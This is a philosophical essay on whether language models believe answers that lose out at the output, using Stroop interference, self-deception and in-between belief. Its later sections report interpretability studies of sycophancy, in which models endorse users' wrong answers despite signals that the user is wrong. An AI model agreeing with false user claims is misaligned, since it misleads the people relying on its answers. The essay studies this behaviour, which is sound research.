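In *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025), Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues object that models like this one reproduce the effect by adjusting pathway strengths but don't show why interference arises. In their network, they varied how strongly the written word fed into colour naming. A strong word signal made naming faster but produced more errors when word and colour conflicted. At the setting that best balanced speed against errors, the network still got 17% of the conflicting cases wrong. On their account, interference is a side effect of making the system fast overall. Neither model requires that anyone believe the wrong answer.

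### The case for the candidate reading

Suppose a woman is asked to name the ink colour of the word RED, printed in green, and says "green" a tenth of a second late. She computed "red" as a response, and this affected her behaviour, but nobody would say she believed the ink was red. She could see that it was green, she would have bet on green, and she didn't otherwise think or act as if the ink were red.

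Warsaw's position in the Polish prompt looks much like that of "red" in the Stroop task. A pathway supports it, it competes with London at the output, and it lowers London's probability. If this kind of support and competition isn't enough to make "red" a belief, it isn't enough to make Warsaw one either.

Response strength also seems to be the wrong kind of measure for belief. In the network, the word RED produces an activation of 0.93 or 0.20 depending on the task, but the woman is equally sure in both tasks that the word on the card is "red". The psychologists Monsell, Taylor and Murphy attribute differences in how much words interfere to how strongly each word activates a competing colour name. A word that people merely associate with a colour can therefore interfere a little. "Lemon" might slow someone naming blue ink, but it would be strange to say that she slightly believes the ink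 is yellow.

Practice can also change which answer interferes with the other. Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to call some arbitrary shapes by the names of colours, and then showed them the shapes in coloured ink. After a day of practice, the ink interfered with naming the shape, but the shape's name didn't interfere with naming the ink. After 20 days this had reversed, and a shape called "green" slowed people who were trying to say that its ink was red. Presumably their opinions about the ink had not changed, and they had just become very good at producing the shape's name.

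Language models also get better at producing answers they have seen often. Yu and colleagues found that models gave a country's real capital more reliably when the country appeared often in their training text. Someone who thinks the losing answer is only a candidate can say that training has made "Warsaw" a strong response to questions about Poland, as practice made "green" a strong response to a shape.

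### Where the comparison breaks down

In the Stroop task, the word RED correctly answers the question "What does the card say?" and makes no claim about the ink. It interferes only because the experimenter asked for the ink color, a question with the same possible replies. Recall and copying, however, both supply an answer to the same question, "What is the capital of Poland?" If recall produces Warsaw, then Warsaw is a rival answer to the question the user asked.

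The answer depends on what the recall pathway is doing. The head that Yu and colleagues found seemed to promote place names in general, which is a bit like reading the word on a Stroop card whatever the question. We could learn more by asking for Poland's largest port instead of its capital. A pathway that recalls capitals should then stop supporting Warsaw, but one that merely associates "Poland" with "Warsaw" would still support it.

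A capable model also answers "Warsaw" if the user deletes the false sentence "The capital of Poland is London". In the Stroop task, by contrast, the woman has no tendency to say "red" if the experimenter replaces the word RED with a row of green Xs, because only the card was supporting that answer. The support for "Warsaw" comes from something the model has in every conversation, as we would expect if it has a standing belief.

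London corresponds to the Stroop word much better than Warsaw does, because it is on the page and a well-practised process turns it into a response. Since the model answers "London", the Polish prompt is like a trial on which the woman sees RED in green ink and says "red", as people occasionally do. The losing answer on that trial is "green", and most of us would say that she knew the ink was green and misspoke.

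So in the Stroop task, people don't believe the losing answer when they respond correctly, but they do believe it when they slip. In the network, support for both kinds of losing answer arrives at the same output units. Knowing that an answer competed at the output and lost therefore doesn't tell us whether the person believes it.

I think the first half of the argument still holds. Computing an answer isn't enough for believing it, even when the answer affects what someone does, so Warsaw's 6 points in the invented sum don't show that the model believes anything. The second half, that Warsaw is only a candidate, doesn't follow. A defender could still say that the model has a standing belief about Warsaw, and that the 6 points are just a response the belief produced.

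The candidate reading is stronger in the Seattle case, where there is no false sentence to delete. Olympia could be like "green" on a trial where the woman slipped, or it could be a name that often appears near "Washington". The competition looks the same in both cases.

### Stroop tests for language models

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 models from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, and compared the results with published human data. In their Stroop test, a written colour label replaces the ink, and the model has to name the label and ignore the word. The researchers measure accuracy instead of speed.

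| | Accuracy when word and colour match | Accuracy when they conflict | Replies that give the word when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

Conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 37 points and people's by 5. In more than four in five of their errors on conflicting trials, the models gave the word they had to ignore.

Some of this may not be competition. A model might misunderstand the instructions and always repeat the word. It would then get every matching trial right and every conflicting trial wrong. Hou and colleagues warn that doing well on the matching trials doesn't show that a model understood the task.

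Larger models seemed less distractible. Across all 54 models, the drop in accuracy was 32 points bigger than in people, but among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was less than 10 points. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend with size across the full set. They also didn't test people on the text version, so part of the gap between models and people could come from the change of format.

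CogBattery's Stroop scores show which answer won, but not how much support the other one had. A model that correctly says "green" might have given "red" a probability of 40% or almost zero. Both answers are also in the prompt, so the test doesn't put an answer recalled from memory in competition with one copied from the prompt.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measures the losing answer's support directly, and its task does involve something the model learned in training. One prompt says that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and asks for a word related to "doctor" using only this glossary. The right answer is "forest", and the tempting one is "hospital". Wang subtracts the tempting answer's log probability from the right answer's, which gives a gap that works like a gap between logits. A second prompt replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has weaker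 associations, such as "class". Interference is the amount by which the gap is smaller in the "doctor" prompt.

For a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, the gap was 8.03 with "doctor" and averaged 16.64 with the neutral words, so the interference was 8.61. Even with "doctor", "forest" was still about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital", so a test of accuracy would have missed the effect.

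Wang ran 176 such items, each in four kinds of prompt, on 11 models from four families. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. To measure the pull of the ordinary meaning, Wang also asked for a word related to "doctor" without any glossary and measured how much higher "hospital" scored than "forest". Each extra point of difference predicted about 0.11 points more interference, after controlling for factors such as word frequency and model size.

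That average covers four kinds of redefinition. The link was clear when the new meaning was arbitrary or technical, and when the word already had two meanings, as "jaguar" does. But Wang found no reliable link for antonyms, such as defining "small" as "big", although these are the closest to the original Stroop task. The antonym prompts asked for a synonym instead of a related word, which may have affected the result.

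Interference could mean that the familiar answer gained support or that the new one lost some. Wang tested this for antonyms in five small models by copying the network's internal state from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one at three words (the word being defined, its new meaning, and the later repetition of the word). This restored nearly all of the lost gap between the two answers' logits. In four of the five models, it lowered the familiar answer's logit by 3 to 6 points and changed the new answer's by less than 2. So the familiar answer seems to have gained support from the conflicting prompt.

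"Hospital" is a good example of a losing answer that is only a candidate. A model may well believe that doctors work in hospitals, but that belief is compatible with the glossary and with answering "forest". The model doesn't need to believe that "hospital" is the right answer here.

If a model treats "The capital of Poland is London" as a rule for the conversation, Warsaw could likewise be only a leftover association. But a statement about Poland, unlike a definition, can be false. If the model takes the sentence as a report about the world, it can't accept it and also keep its belief about Warsaw without contradicting itself, so Warsaw would be more than a leftover association.

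### Are there any unbelieved candidates?

All of this assumes that someone can have an answer in mind without believing it. The Spinozan view denies this, holding that people at first believe any claim they consider. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued for it in 1991, and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Thinking is Believing* (2014), defends a version that allows no exceptions. He means that considering a claim raises people's confidence in it enough to affect their behaviour in the right circumstances, not that it makes them certain. On his account, people believe a claim without effort but need effort to reject it.

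Much of the evidence comes from experiments that distract people. In one, participants read made-up definitions, such as "A suffa is a cloud", and after each one the screen showed whether it was true or false. Sometimes a tone interrupted them and they had to press a button. Participants correctly remembered 55% of the true statements without an interruption and 58% with one, but for the false statements the figure fell from 55% to 35%. People who were interrupted tended to remember false statements as true. If believing and rejecting were equally hard, the interruption should have harmed memory for both kinds of statement.

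People have also acted on details marked as false. Participants in another study read about two crimes, with true details in black text and false details in red, and then recommended prison sentences. Those who could concentrate recommended about 6 years when the false details made the crime look less serious and 7 when they made it look worse. Those who had to watch for a number while reading recommended 5 and 11 years respectively. Mandelbaum counts a state as a belief only if it can affect behaviour and serve as a premise for further conclusions, and the false details seem to have done both.

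There is good reason to doubt Mandelbaum's conclusion. Uri Hasson and colleagues found the effect for claims that are uninformative when false, such as "this person walks barefoot to work", but not for claims that are informative when false, such as "this person owns a television". Mandelbaum replies that someone without a television is unusual enough that people think longer about them and so remember them better. He may be right, but then the memory results depend on how long people think about a statement, which makes them weaker evidence about the first instant of understanding.

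Plausibility is a bigger problem for Gilbert's view. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) point out in *Plausibility matters* that if people believe everything they understand before they evaluate it, a claim's plausibility shouldn't affect whether they believe it at first. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated one of Gilbert's studies with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people more often mistook false ones for true, as Gilbert would predict, but when they were implausible, people more often mistook true ones for false.

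A simple explanation is that people sometimes forget whether a statement was true and guess from how likely it sounds. A made-up definition doesn't sound especially unlikely, so they guess "true". Mandelbaum could answer that people reject implausible claims very quickly and then miss the correction, but then the memory experiments no longer support his view much more than its rival.

Even if he is right, the woman in the Stroop task needn't have believed that the ink was red. His claim covers only thoughts that can be true or false, such as "the ink is red," and there is no reason to think that she had that thought. The word "red" by itself is neither true nor false, so his claim doesn't cover it.

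Mandelbaum's view gives more reason to think a language model believes the London answer than the Warsaw one. The prompt contains a complete claim about London, and a model with a mind like the one Mandelbaum describes would believe that claim on reading it. The logits show support only for the word "Warsaw", and the model would believe that answer too only if the network also represented the claim that Warsaw is the capital. Mandelbaum would accept that the model then had contradictory beliefs, since he thinks people have them all the time.

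It is unclear whether models have minds like that. The human experiments work by distracting people before they can reject what they have just understood. A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whatever the prompt, and if the prompt labels a sentence false, the label is still in the context when the model answers. A model that repeated the sentence anyway might just be copying it.

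Mandelbaum also distinguishes what people automatically accept from what they endorse, which is what they sincerely say they believe after thinking about it. He thinks people often accept things they would never endorse. Someone who asks whether a model really believes that Warsaw is the capital is probably asking about something closer to endorsement. Learning that the model had accepted Warsaw, along with London and every other claim it had processed, wouldn't help them much.

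## Is the losing answer suppressed as a self-deceiver suppresses a belief?

Researchers who study how models work say that a component suppresses an answer when it lowers that answer's score. A person who suppresses a belief holds it without realising it and has some reason for keeping it out of mind. If we treat these uses of the word as the same, we assume without argument that the model believed Warsaw. Self-deception is the usual example of suppressed belief in people, so we can ask whether a losing answer is anything like the belief a self-deceiver suppresses.

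Suppose a shop owner says that a seventeen-year-old has been taking money from the till. The boy's father insists that his son is innocent. When the owner offers to show him the security footage, the father says he doesn't need to see it. When his son comes home with an expensive phone, he doesn't ask how the boy paid for it. But the father has started locking his wallet in a drawer at night. The father's friends say that deep down he knows, but philosophers disagree about whether he does.

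### What does the father believe?

The traditional account treats self-deception as a lie people tell themselves. A liar believes one thing and gets someone else to believe the opposite, so the father would have to believe that his son is guilty and get himself to believe that his son is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two puzzles that this account raises. It seems impossible to consciously believe both things at once, and it seems impossible to fall for a trick you know you are playing.

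Donald Davidson held that a self-deceiver has both beliefs, with a boundary between them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he denied that this creates two agents in one head and said only that the mind is "not wholly integrated". The father believes that his son took the money and believes that he didn't, but he never combines these into the belief that his son both did and didn't. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were also fragmented, but he had no motive for keeping them apart. On Davidson's account, the father acquires the belief that his son is innocent only because his belief that his son is guilty distresses him.

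Robert Audi argues that the father holds only one of the two beliefs. The father unconsciously believes that his son is guilty, and he sincerely says that his son is innocent without believing it. This explains the locked drawer well. Critics reply that if the father's only belief is the true one, he hardly seems deceived and looks more like someone who avoids thinking about an unpleasant fact.

Tamar Szabó Gendler thinks that the father is pretending. He imagines that his son is innocent, and this make-believe does most of what a belief normally does, feeling like one when he examines his own mind and guiding his actions in a wide range of circumstances. Doggett's *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler* quotes her as saying that such a person often believes the truth all the while. So on her account the father may believe the truth, but his self-deception alone wouldn't prove that he does,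 and it would never give him two contradictory beliefs. Wei (2020), in *The role of pretense in the process of self-deception*, objects that the father's state may start as pretence but is better understood as a belief.

The philosopher Alfred Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that the puzzles about self-deception come from comparing it with lying. In one ordinary sense, deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false. Mele once mistakenly told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. He deceived his son without intending to and without knowing the truth. The father who wants his son to be innocent can deceive himself in the same way if that wish distorts how he treats the evidence.

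Mele cites an experiment in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave 161 students an article claiming that caffeine endangers women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but heavy consumption didn't make men more sceptical. In another study, where the reported danger was fairly mild, the difference among the women disappeared. The women who felt threatened probably read the article more critically or less carefully, so we don't have to suppose that they first believed it and then talked themselves out of it.

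Similarly, the father might look harder for holes in the owner's story than he would if a stranger's son were accused, and more easily remember times when the boy was honest. He might also think that wrongly taking his son for a thief would be much worse than wrongly trusting him, and so demand more evidence of guilt. Mele can explain the locked drawer too, because the father may think there is a significant chance that his son is guilty while still believing that he isn't. Critics say that suspicion is too weak to explain cases where almost everything except a person's words points to the hidden belief.

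Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, proposed that a self-deceiver must hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it. They tested this by asking people to identify recordings of their own and other people's voices. People sometimes failed to recognise their own voice even though their skin's electrical response suggested that they had recognised it. But other psychologists found almost the same mismatch with other people's voices, which a motive for not hearing oneself can't explain. Sackeim and Gur still held, in their 1997 reply to Mele, *Flavors of self-deception*, that an account of self-deception without a motivated lack of awareness is unsatisfactory.

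Mele's account is at least plausible, so calling a model self-deceived doesn't establish that it believes the losing answer. Anyone who thinks it does believe that answer has to show that the model resembles the father in the ways that would justify saying he has a hidden belief.

### Motive, avoidance and leaks

The father's friends could give three reasons for their claim that he knows. He has a motive for not facing the truth, which explains why this belief stays hidden when his others don't. He refuses the footage and doesn't ask about the phone but will happily discuss anything else about the shop, so something in him seems to register where the unwelcome evidence is. The belief also affects his other behaviour, as when he locks up his wallet.

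In the first invented sum for the Polish prompt, nothing suppresses Warsaw, and it loses only because another answer scores higher. If a head does lower Warsaw's score, that is suppression, but still without a motive, since the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to repeat. People also have interference without a motive. Someone trying to remember an actor's name may keep thinking of a different actor with a similar name, and we don't say she is deceiving herself about the first one.

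Avoidance would require the network to treat evidence for Warsaw differently because it favours Warsaw. Researchers could test for this by adding a true sentence to the prompt, such as "The Polish parliament meets in Warsaw." If the model were like the father, it would discount that sentence more than an equally relevant sentence that supports London. If it only adds up the support for each answer, the sentence should make it more likely to answer Warsaw. No study discussed so far has found that a model discounts evidence in the father's way.

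The 27% chance of saying "Warsaw" in the invented sum doesn't count as a leak, because "Warsaw" would only be a different reply to the same question. To leak, the belief would have to show up in what the model says about other things. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that, since the true answer usually left almost no trace when a model gave the false one.

So the model may well have a standing belief about Warsaw, but we have no reason to call that belief suppressed. The model's reply is more like the geography teacher's slip than the father's denial.

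### When the user has an opinion

Chat assistants are a harder case. Their later training usually relies on people's judgments of which replies are better, and those judgments tend to favour agreement. A user may write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model may agree even though it answers Canberra when nobody has offered an opinion. Researchers call this sycophancy. It differs from the Polish prompt because training has rewarded the agreement that makes the true answer lose.

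In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The suggested answer was always wrong. On average the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway.

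They then used the logit lens to see which answer was ahead at each layer. They scored each option by subtracting the lowest of the four logits from its logit, then dividing by the gap between the highest and the lowest. If the logits are 2, 5, 3 and 1, the option with 3 scores (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. The scores with and without the opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19. The right answer then pulled ahead when there was no opinion, whereas the user's answer pulled ahead when there was one, and in that case the right answer never gained a strong lead.

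Wang and colleagues conclude that user opinions "actively suppress" what the model has learned. They also say that the opinion prevents the preference for the right answer from emerging, and this weaker description fits their curves better. The father's friends think that he worked out the truth and then hid it from himself, whereas Llama never came to favour the right answer, as far as the logit lens can show.

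The lens can only detect an answer that is already in a form the final layer could output. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used a method that doesn't have this limit. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly alone and wrongly after the user gave an opinion. For one question the right answer was helium and the user suggested hydrogen. They saved the internal state at the last token of the prompt without the opinion, inserted it at the same layer of the run with the opinion, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

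share restored = (gap after the swap − gap with the opinion) / (gap without the opinion − gap with the opinion)

Each gap is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the user's answer. If the gap is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after the swap, the share restored is 3/6, or half.

To learn where the model normally looks up its answer, they also swapped the letters on two options, so that helium moved from D to B. Inserting the old state then had almost no effect until layer 17, whereas in the test with the user's opinion it began to have an effect around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model looks up an answer.

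In the study, a few early attention heads carried the user's opinion. The researchers had kept only questions where the model agreed with the user, so agreement started at 100%. It fell to 13.5% when they replaced the output of the four most important heads with those heads' output from the run without the opinion. Most of the same heads mattered when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it, so they aren't just copying a word. They seem to carry something like a pointer to the option the user prefers. The later heads that look up answers to ordinary questions then look up that option instead. When the researchers read those later heads, they found the right answer in the run without the opinion and the user's answer in the run with it.

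On this evidence, the search goes to a different place, and helium is neither outweighed nor suppressed. This is much closer to Mele's father, whose wish steers what he remembers and notices, than to Davidson's father, who has to find the truth before he can hide it. But a biased search doesn't show that the network wants anything, since Mele also describes "cold" biases that work without a motive, such as the tendency to look for evidence that fits a hypothesis already in mind.

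Chen and colleagues found something more like suppression when the user only says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama often changed its answer, but only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. Several of the others carried the correct answer after the user's challenge, and the researchers infer that these heads push it down. This is the best candidate for a suppressed answer in these studies, because some heads appear to both represent the answer and act against it. But the correct answer was also the model's first answer, so the heads might suppress any answer that the user challenges, right or wrong. Researchers could test this by running the same experiment on questions that the model first answered incorrectly.

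*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the heads most closely linked to such reversals attend more to the user's disagreement and less to the earlier conversation. This need not be avoidance, like the father looking away from the footage. A head's attention weights always add up to 100%, so a head that attends more to the disagreement has to attend less to something else. Avoidance would mean attending less to the evidence for the right answer in particular.

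### A signal that the user is wrong

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the strongest case that models detect a user's error even when they agree with it. He ranked attention heads by how differently they behaved when a user's opinion was wrong and when it was right, then ranked them again using false and true statements that no user had endorsed. Across twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters, the top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40% to 87%. When he silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with wrong opinions 81% of the time instead of 28%, but its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

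This is good evidence that the heads help a model resist a false opinion. It is weaker evidence for the title's claim, because Pandey averaged the heads' behaviour over all the prompts with wrong opinions, and Gemma resisted most of those. The signal might be weak or missing when Gemma agreed. To find out, one would have to compare the signal in the cases where Gemma gave in with the signal in those where it didn't.

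Even if the signal appears every time, a model can mark Sydney as wrong without believing that the capital is Canberra. The signal would be much better evidence of belief if the right answer also kept its support while the model agreed with the user.

### Can training stand in for a motive?

A motive is supposed to explain why the father hides this belief and not others. Training that rewards agreement can similarly explain why a model fails to give specifically the facts that its user denies. Chen and colleagues found some support for this when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its later training. The heads that look up answers had almost the same average effect before the training (0.117) as after it (0.118), while the average effect of the ten strongest heads that carry the user's opinion more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116.

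But seven of the ten heads were already among the strongest in the version without assistant training. To test that version, the researchers had to replace the user's opinion with a bare statement that a given answer was correct, which makes the prompt nearly the same as the Polish one. A model trained only to predict text already tends to follow what the text asserts, and later training seems to have strengthened this tendency in assistants. Wang and colleagues' seven models also included Pythia, which never had such training. If suppressing a belief requires a motive, and that motive is supposed to come from training for agreement, the same behaviour in Pythia must have another explanation.

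Motives also respond to what is at stake now. If the police were about to charge the man's other son with the theft, he would probably watch the footage. A trained tendency could be more like a flinch, which evolution explains but no present desire controls. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed almost equally often with users who called themselves beginners and users who claimed to be experts. The difference was at most 4.4 points in any model. The models agreed 13.6 points more often on average when the opinion came from the user ("I believe") than when it came from a third person ("they believe"). An expert's opinion is better evidence than a beginner's, so the models were apparently not weighing the opinion as evidence. Wanting to please the user would explain this pattern, but so would a habit of going along with whoever is speaking. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers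 could test whether the agreement disappears when the user says they will be annoyed if the model doesn't correct them.

A bigger difference between the father and the model is that the father has a motive not to *believe* that his son is guilty, because the belief itself hurts. Training rewards replies, so a model that agrees about Sydney gets the same reward whether or not its internal state still favours Canberra. At most, the reward could give it a motive not to say Canberra. A courtier who praises the king's poetry has that kind of motive, and he knows that the poems are bad. If the model were like him, it would have an ordinary belief that the answer is Canberra and not report it. It would not be deceiving itself, and whether its reply was dishonest would be a separate question.

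Pandey's other experiments fit the idea that this kind of training mostly changes what a model says, rather than its internal signal for error. When he trained two models to stop agreeing with false opinions, agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe he had built to detect wrong opinions detected false statements about as well after the training as before. Meta's update of its 70-billion-parameter Llama from version 3.1 to 3.3 reduced agreement from 39% to 3.5%, but the heads that the two tasks share changed little.

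## Could the model neither believe nor fail to believe the losing answer?

A father may insist that his son is innocent and still lock away his wallet. The question of whether he believes his son is innocent may have no yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel takes this view of self-deception and of many everyday states of mind, which he calls in-between beliefs. If a model's grasp of the Polish capital were an in-between belief, it would be misleading to say either that the model believes the losing answer or that it doesn't.

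### Fitting part of a pattern

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She finds the case that the races are equally intelligent convincing, and sincerely argues for it whenever the subject comes up. But when she looks around a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. A clever comment from one of them surprises her more than the same comment from a white student, and this affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is capable than she would for a white one. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

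If believing something means fitting a pattern of dispositions, as dispositionalists hold, Juliet fits only part of the pattern for believing that all races are equally intelligent. She sincerely concludes that they are whenever she thinks about the question, but she doesn't treat people accordingly. We leave out one of these facts whether we say that she believes it or that she doesn't.

Schwitzgebel compares Juliet to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. He can tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it is stable, and tell a friend who needs to print her dissertation that it isn't. A full description would include when it crashes. Similarly, "she believes in equality" is a good answer for someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, but a bad one for a black student deciding whether to take her class.

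When people's reactions don't match what they think, they usually still have the belief. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground still believes that it will hold him. His fear is a narrow exception, and he otherwise thinks and plans like someone who knows the floor is solid. Juliet's case is different because her exceptions include many of her judgments about particular people, and nothing excuses them.

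Schwitzgebel says there can be in-between cases of belief even if dispositionalism is false. Representationalists also say that a state must do certain things to count as a belief, and a state can do some of them without doing the rest.

### Why this isn't 50% confidence

Schwitzgebel gives another example, in which a student called Ellen agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet when she talks about a male anarchist, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine. She is sure of the rule when someone states it, but she would be just as sure that it has exceptions if "anarquista" came to mind, so it would be wrong to describe her as, say, 60% confident in the rule.

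Suppose we ask two models for the capital of Poland in 100 different wordings. One model says Warsaw half the time on every wording. The other says Warsaw 95% of the time on 50 of the wordings and 5% of the time on the other 50. Both say Warsaw half the time overall, but only the first behaves as if it were unsure. The second might bet heavily for or against Warsaw, depending on how the question is worded.

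Rowbottom (2007) replies in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief* that degrees of belief can handle such cases, because a person's confidence can depend on what other information they have. A model could be 99% confident in Warsaw given the question alone, and 27% confident given the question and the false sentence about London. On this account, an in-between belief is a degree of belief that changes a lot with context.

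Schwitzgebel objects that this gives us no way to describe Juliet's attitude in general, such as whether she believes that the races are equal while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about nothing relevant. Rowbottom could answer that her general attitude is the full list of her degrees of belief, one for each context. But such a list would be hard to distinguish from a profile of dispositions.

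The two accounts differ more clearly about what can happen within a single context. Juliet might agree with a black student's essay in favour of racial equality and still mark it too low. No single degree of belief explains both reactions. So the best evidence that a model is in between would be a split within one conversation, rather than a change from one conversation to another. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models showed little sign of such a split, since one degree of belief predicted their decisions about as well as two.

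### A profile for Warsaw

Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, which is belief with consciousness left aside, suggest what to ask a model about Warsaw. We would first ask, "What is the capital of Poland?" Then we would ask it again after the sentence "The capital of Poland is London". In that same conversation, we would next ask whether the sentence was true. Finally, we would say, "My employer pays only for trips to capital cities. Will it pay for my trip to Warsaw?"

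The last question tests whether the model can combine the fact with something new. Asking which river runs through the Polish capital is a weaker test, since the model might link "Poland" directly to "Vistula". Researchers should also ask the last two questions in separate copies of the conversation. Otherwise, a model that had just called the sentence false could base its travel advice on its own correction.

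Here are four invented models that behave identically on the first two questions:

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Poland? | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| The same, after the false sentence | London | London | London | London |
| Was that sentence true? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Will my employer pay for Warsaw? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

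Model A is like the man on the glass floor. It says London in a narrow set of circumstances, perhaps because it is going along with the user, and otherwise treats Warsaw as the capital. It believes* that the capital is Warsaw, so it believes* the losing answer.

Model B behaves as if the user had convinced it. During this conversation it doesn't believe* that Warsaw is the capital. But a belief* should be fairly stable unless new evidence comes in, and one unsupported sentence is poor evidence. Across all its conversations, Model B could count as an in-between case.

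Models C and D are in-between cases even within the conversation. Model C rejects the sentence about London, then gives travel advice that would be right only if the sentence were true. Like Juliet, it gets the general claim right and the particular case wrong. Model D agrees that the capital is London but advises the traveller as if it were Warsaw. Schwitzgebel describes a similar character, Kaipeng, who sincerely accepts the Stoic argument that death isn't bad but still trembles on the battlefield.

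In practice, each cell would contain a percentage. If Model C called the sentence false only 55% of the time, it might just be unsure. It would be a clear in-between case if it nearly always rejected the sentence, in many wordings, and nearly always gave the wrong travel advice.

Schwitzgebel says that the more of the typical dispositions someone has, and the more central they are, the better the belief fits. Rowbottom points out that nobody can list all the typical dispositions, so it is unclear what it means to have a large proportion of them. For example, adding ten more travel questions to the table would make Model D look much more like a believer in Warsaw. It is therefore sensible to report the profile instead of a total score, as Schwitzgebel recommends.

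In the Seattle case, the model could also be in between believing and not believing the losing answer. Schwitzgebel notes that people often recognise a fact when someone states it but can't produce it themselves, as with the last names of many people he knew in college. A model might say Seattle when asked for the capital of Washington but reliably pick Olympia when asked to choose between the two cities. It would then have some of the dispositions of someone who believes Olympia is the capital, but not the most basic one, which is to answer Olympia when asked for the capital. If it gave each city about half the time whatever the wording, it would only be unsure.

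It may also be possible to know something without quite believing it. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is closed. He realises he needs a new route, but he still drives towards the bridge the next two mornings. Schwitzgebel says that Ben knew all along that the bridge was closed but only in-between believed it, because knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. By this standard, Model C might know that Warsaw is the capital without fully believing it. Most epistemologists would disagree, since they think that anyone who knows something also believes it.

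All of this concerns belief*. In Schwitzgebel's own account, belief also depends partly on conscious experience, so a model without any could be at best an in-between believer, even if it said Warsaw every time. The same would be true of everything else the model seems to believe, so this limit isn't specific to losing answers.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) also suggests treating belief in language models as a matter of degree along several dimensions. Models C and D in the table show why several dimensions are better than one. They would get the same score if we counted their answers, but they would be useful for different things.

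### Do models say one thing and choose another?

None of the studies discussed so far tested all four questions on the same fact, but some found that a model's answers in one context don't match its behavior in another. For example, Yang and Jia's models gave wrong answers that they contradicted in a separate conversation, such as naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City.

This case is more like Ellen's than Juliet's. Ellen agrees to the rule about Spanish nouns because the exceptions don't come to mind, and she would probably give it up if they did. A model that names Clinton may likewise have failed to recall where she was born.

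Some inconsistency is too disorderly to count as in-between belief. In 2025 Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. Sometimes it preferred waffles, sometimes eggs, and sometimes it refused to choose until he pressed it. He concluded that it probably had no belief* on the matter. An in-between profile should be orderly enough that we can say when the model will act on Warsaw and when it won't.

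Weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were hard to predict from one decision to another. If such a model reports a 70% chance of disease and then declines to screen the patient, it might have a divided state of mind, or it might have misread the payoffs. We would need to see the same split across many versions of the decision before calling its state of mind in-between.

### Two beliefs instead of half of one

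Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism*, think that Juliet has two complete beliefs, one egalitarian and one racist, stored in separate fragments. The egalitarian belief guides her speech and conscious planning, and the racist one guides quick reactions such as crossing the street to avoid someone. They see no need for an in-between state, because ordinary beliefs that different processes can reach explain the mixed behaviour.

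They also distinguish losing a belief from having trouble reaching it. Stored beliefs can differ in how many processes can reach them, how much effort that takes, and how many conditions allow it. On their account, Model C may store the fact about Warsaw where its checking process can reach it but its travel reasoning can't.

They think that what someone has stored is an empirical question, even when our intuitions about it are unclear. For example, people who know that there are eight planets may never have stored the belief that there are fewer than 127. If so, they should take longer to agree with the claim about 127, because they have to work it out. With a language model, researchers can look for the stored information directly.

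Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, go further and argue that Schwitzgebel has grouped together different kinds of cases. Someone who can remember an old friend's name only with a hint has trouble retrieving a stored belief. Schwitzgebel's Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates, may hold contradictory beliefs. Ben and Juliet have conscious beliefs that conflict with information available only to some of their mental subsystems. Moore and Botterill compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they can't see an object but can still walk around it.

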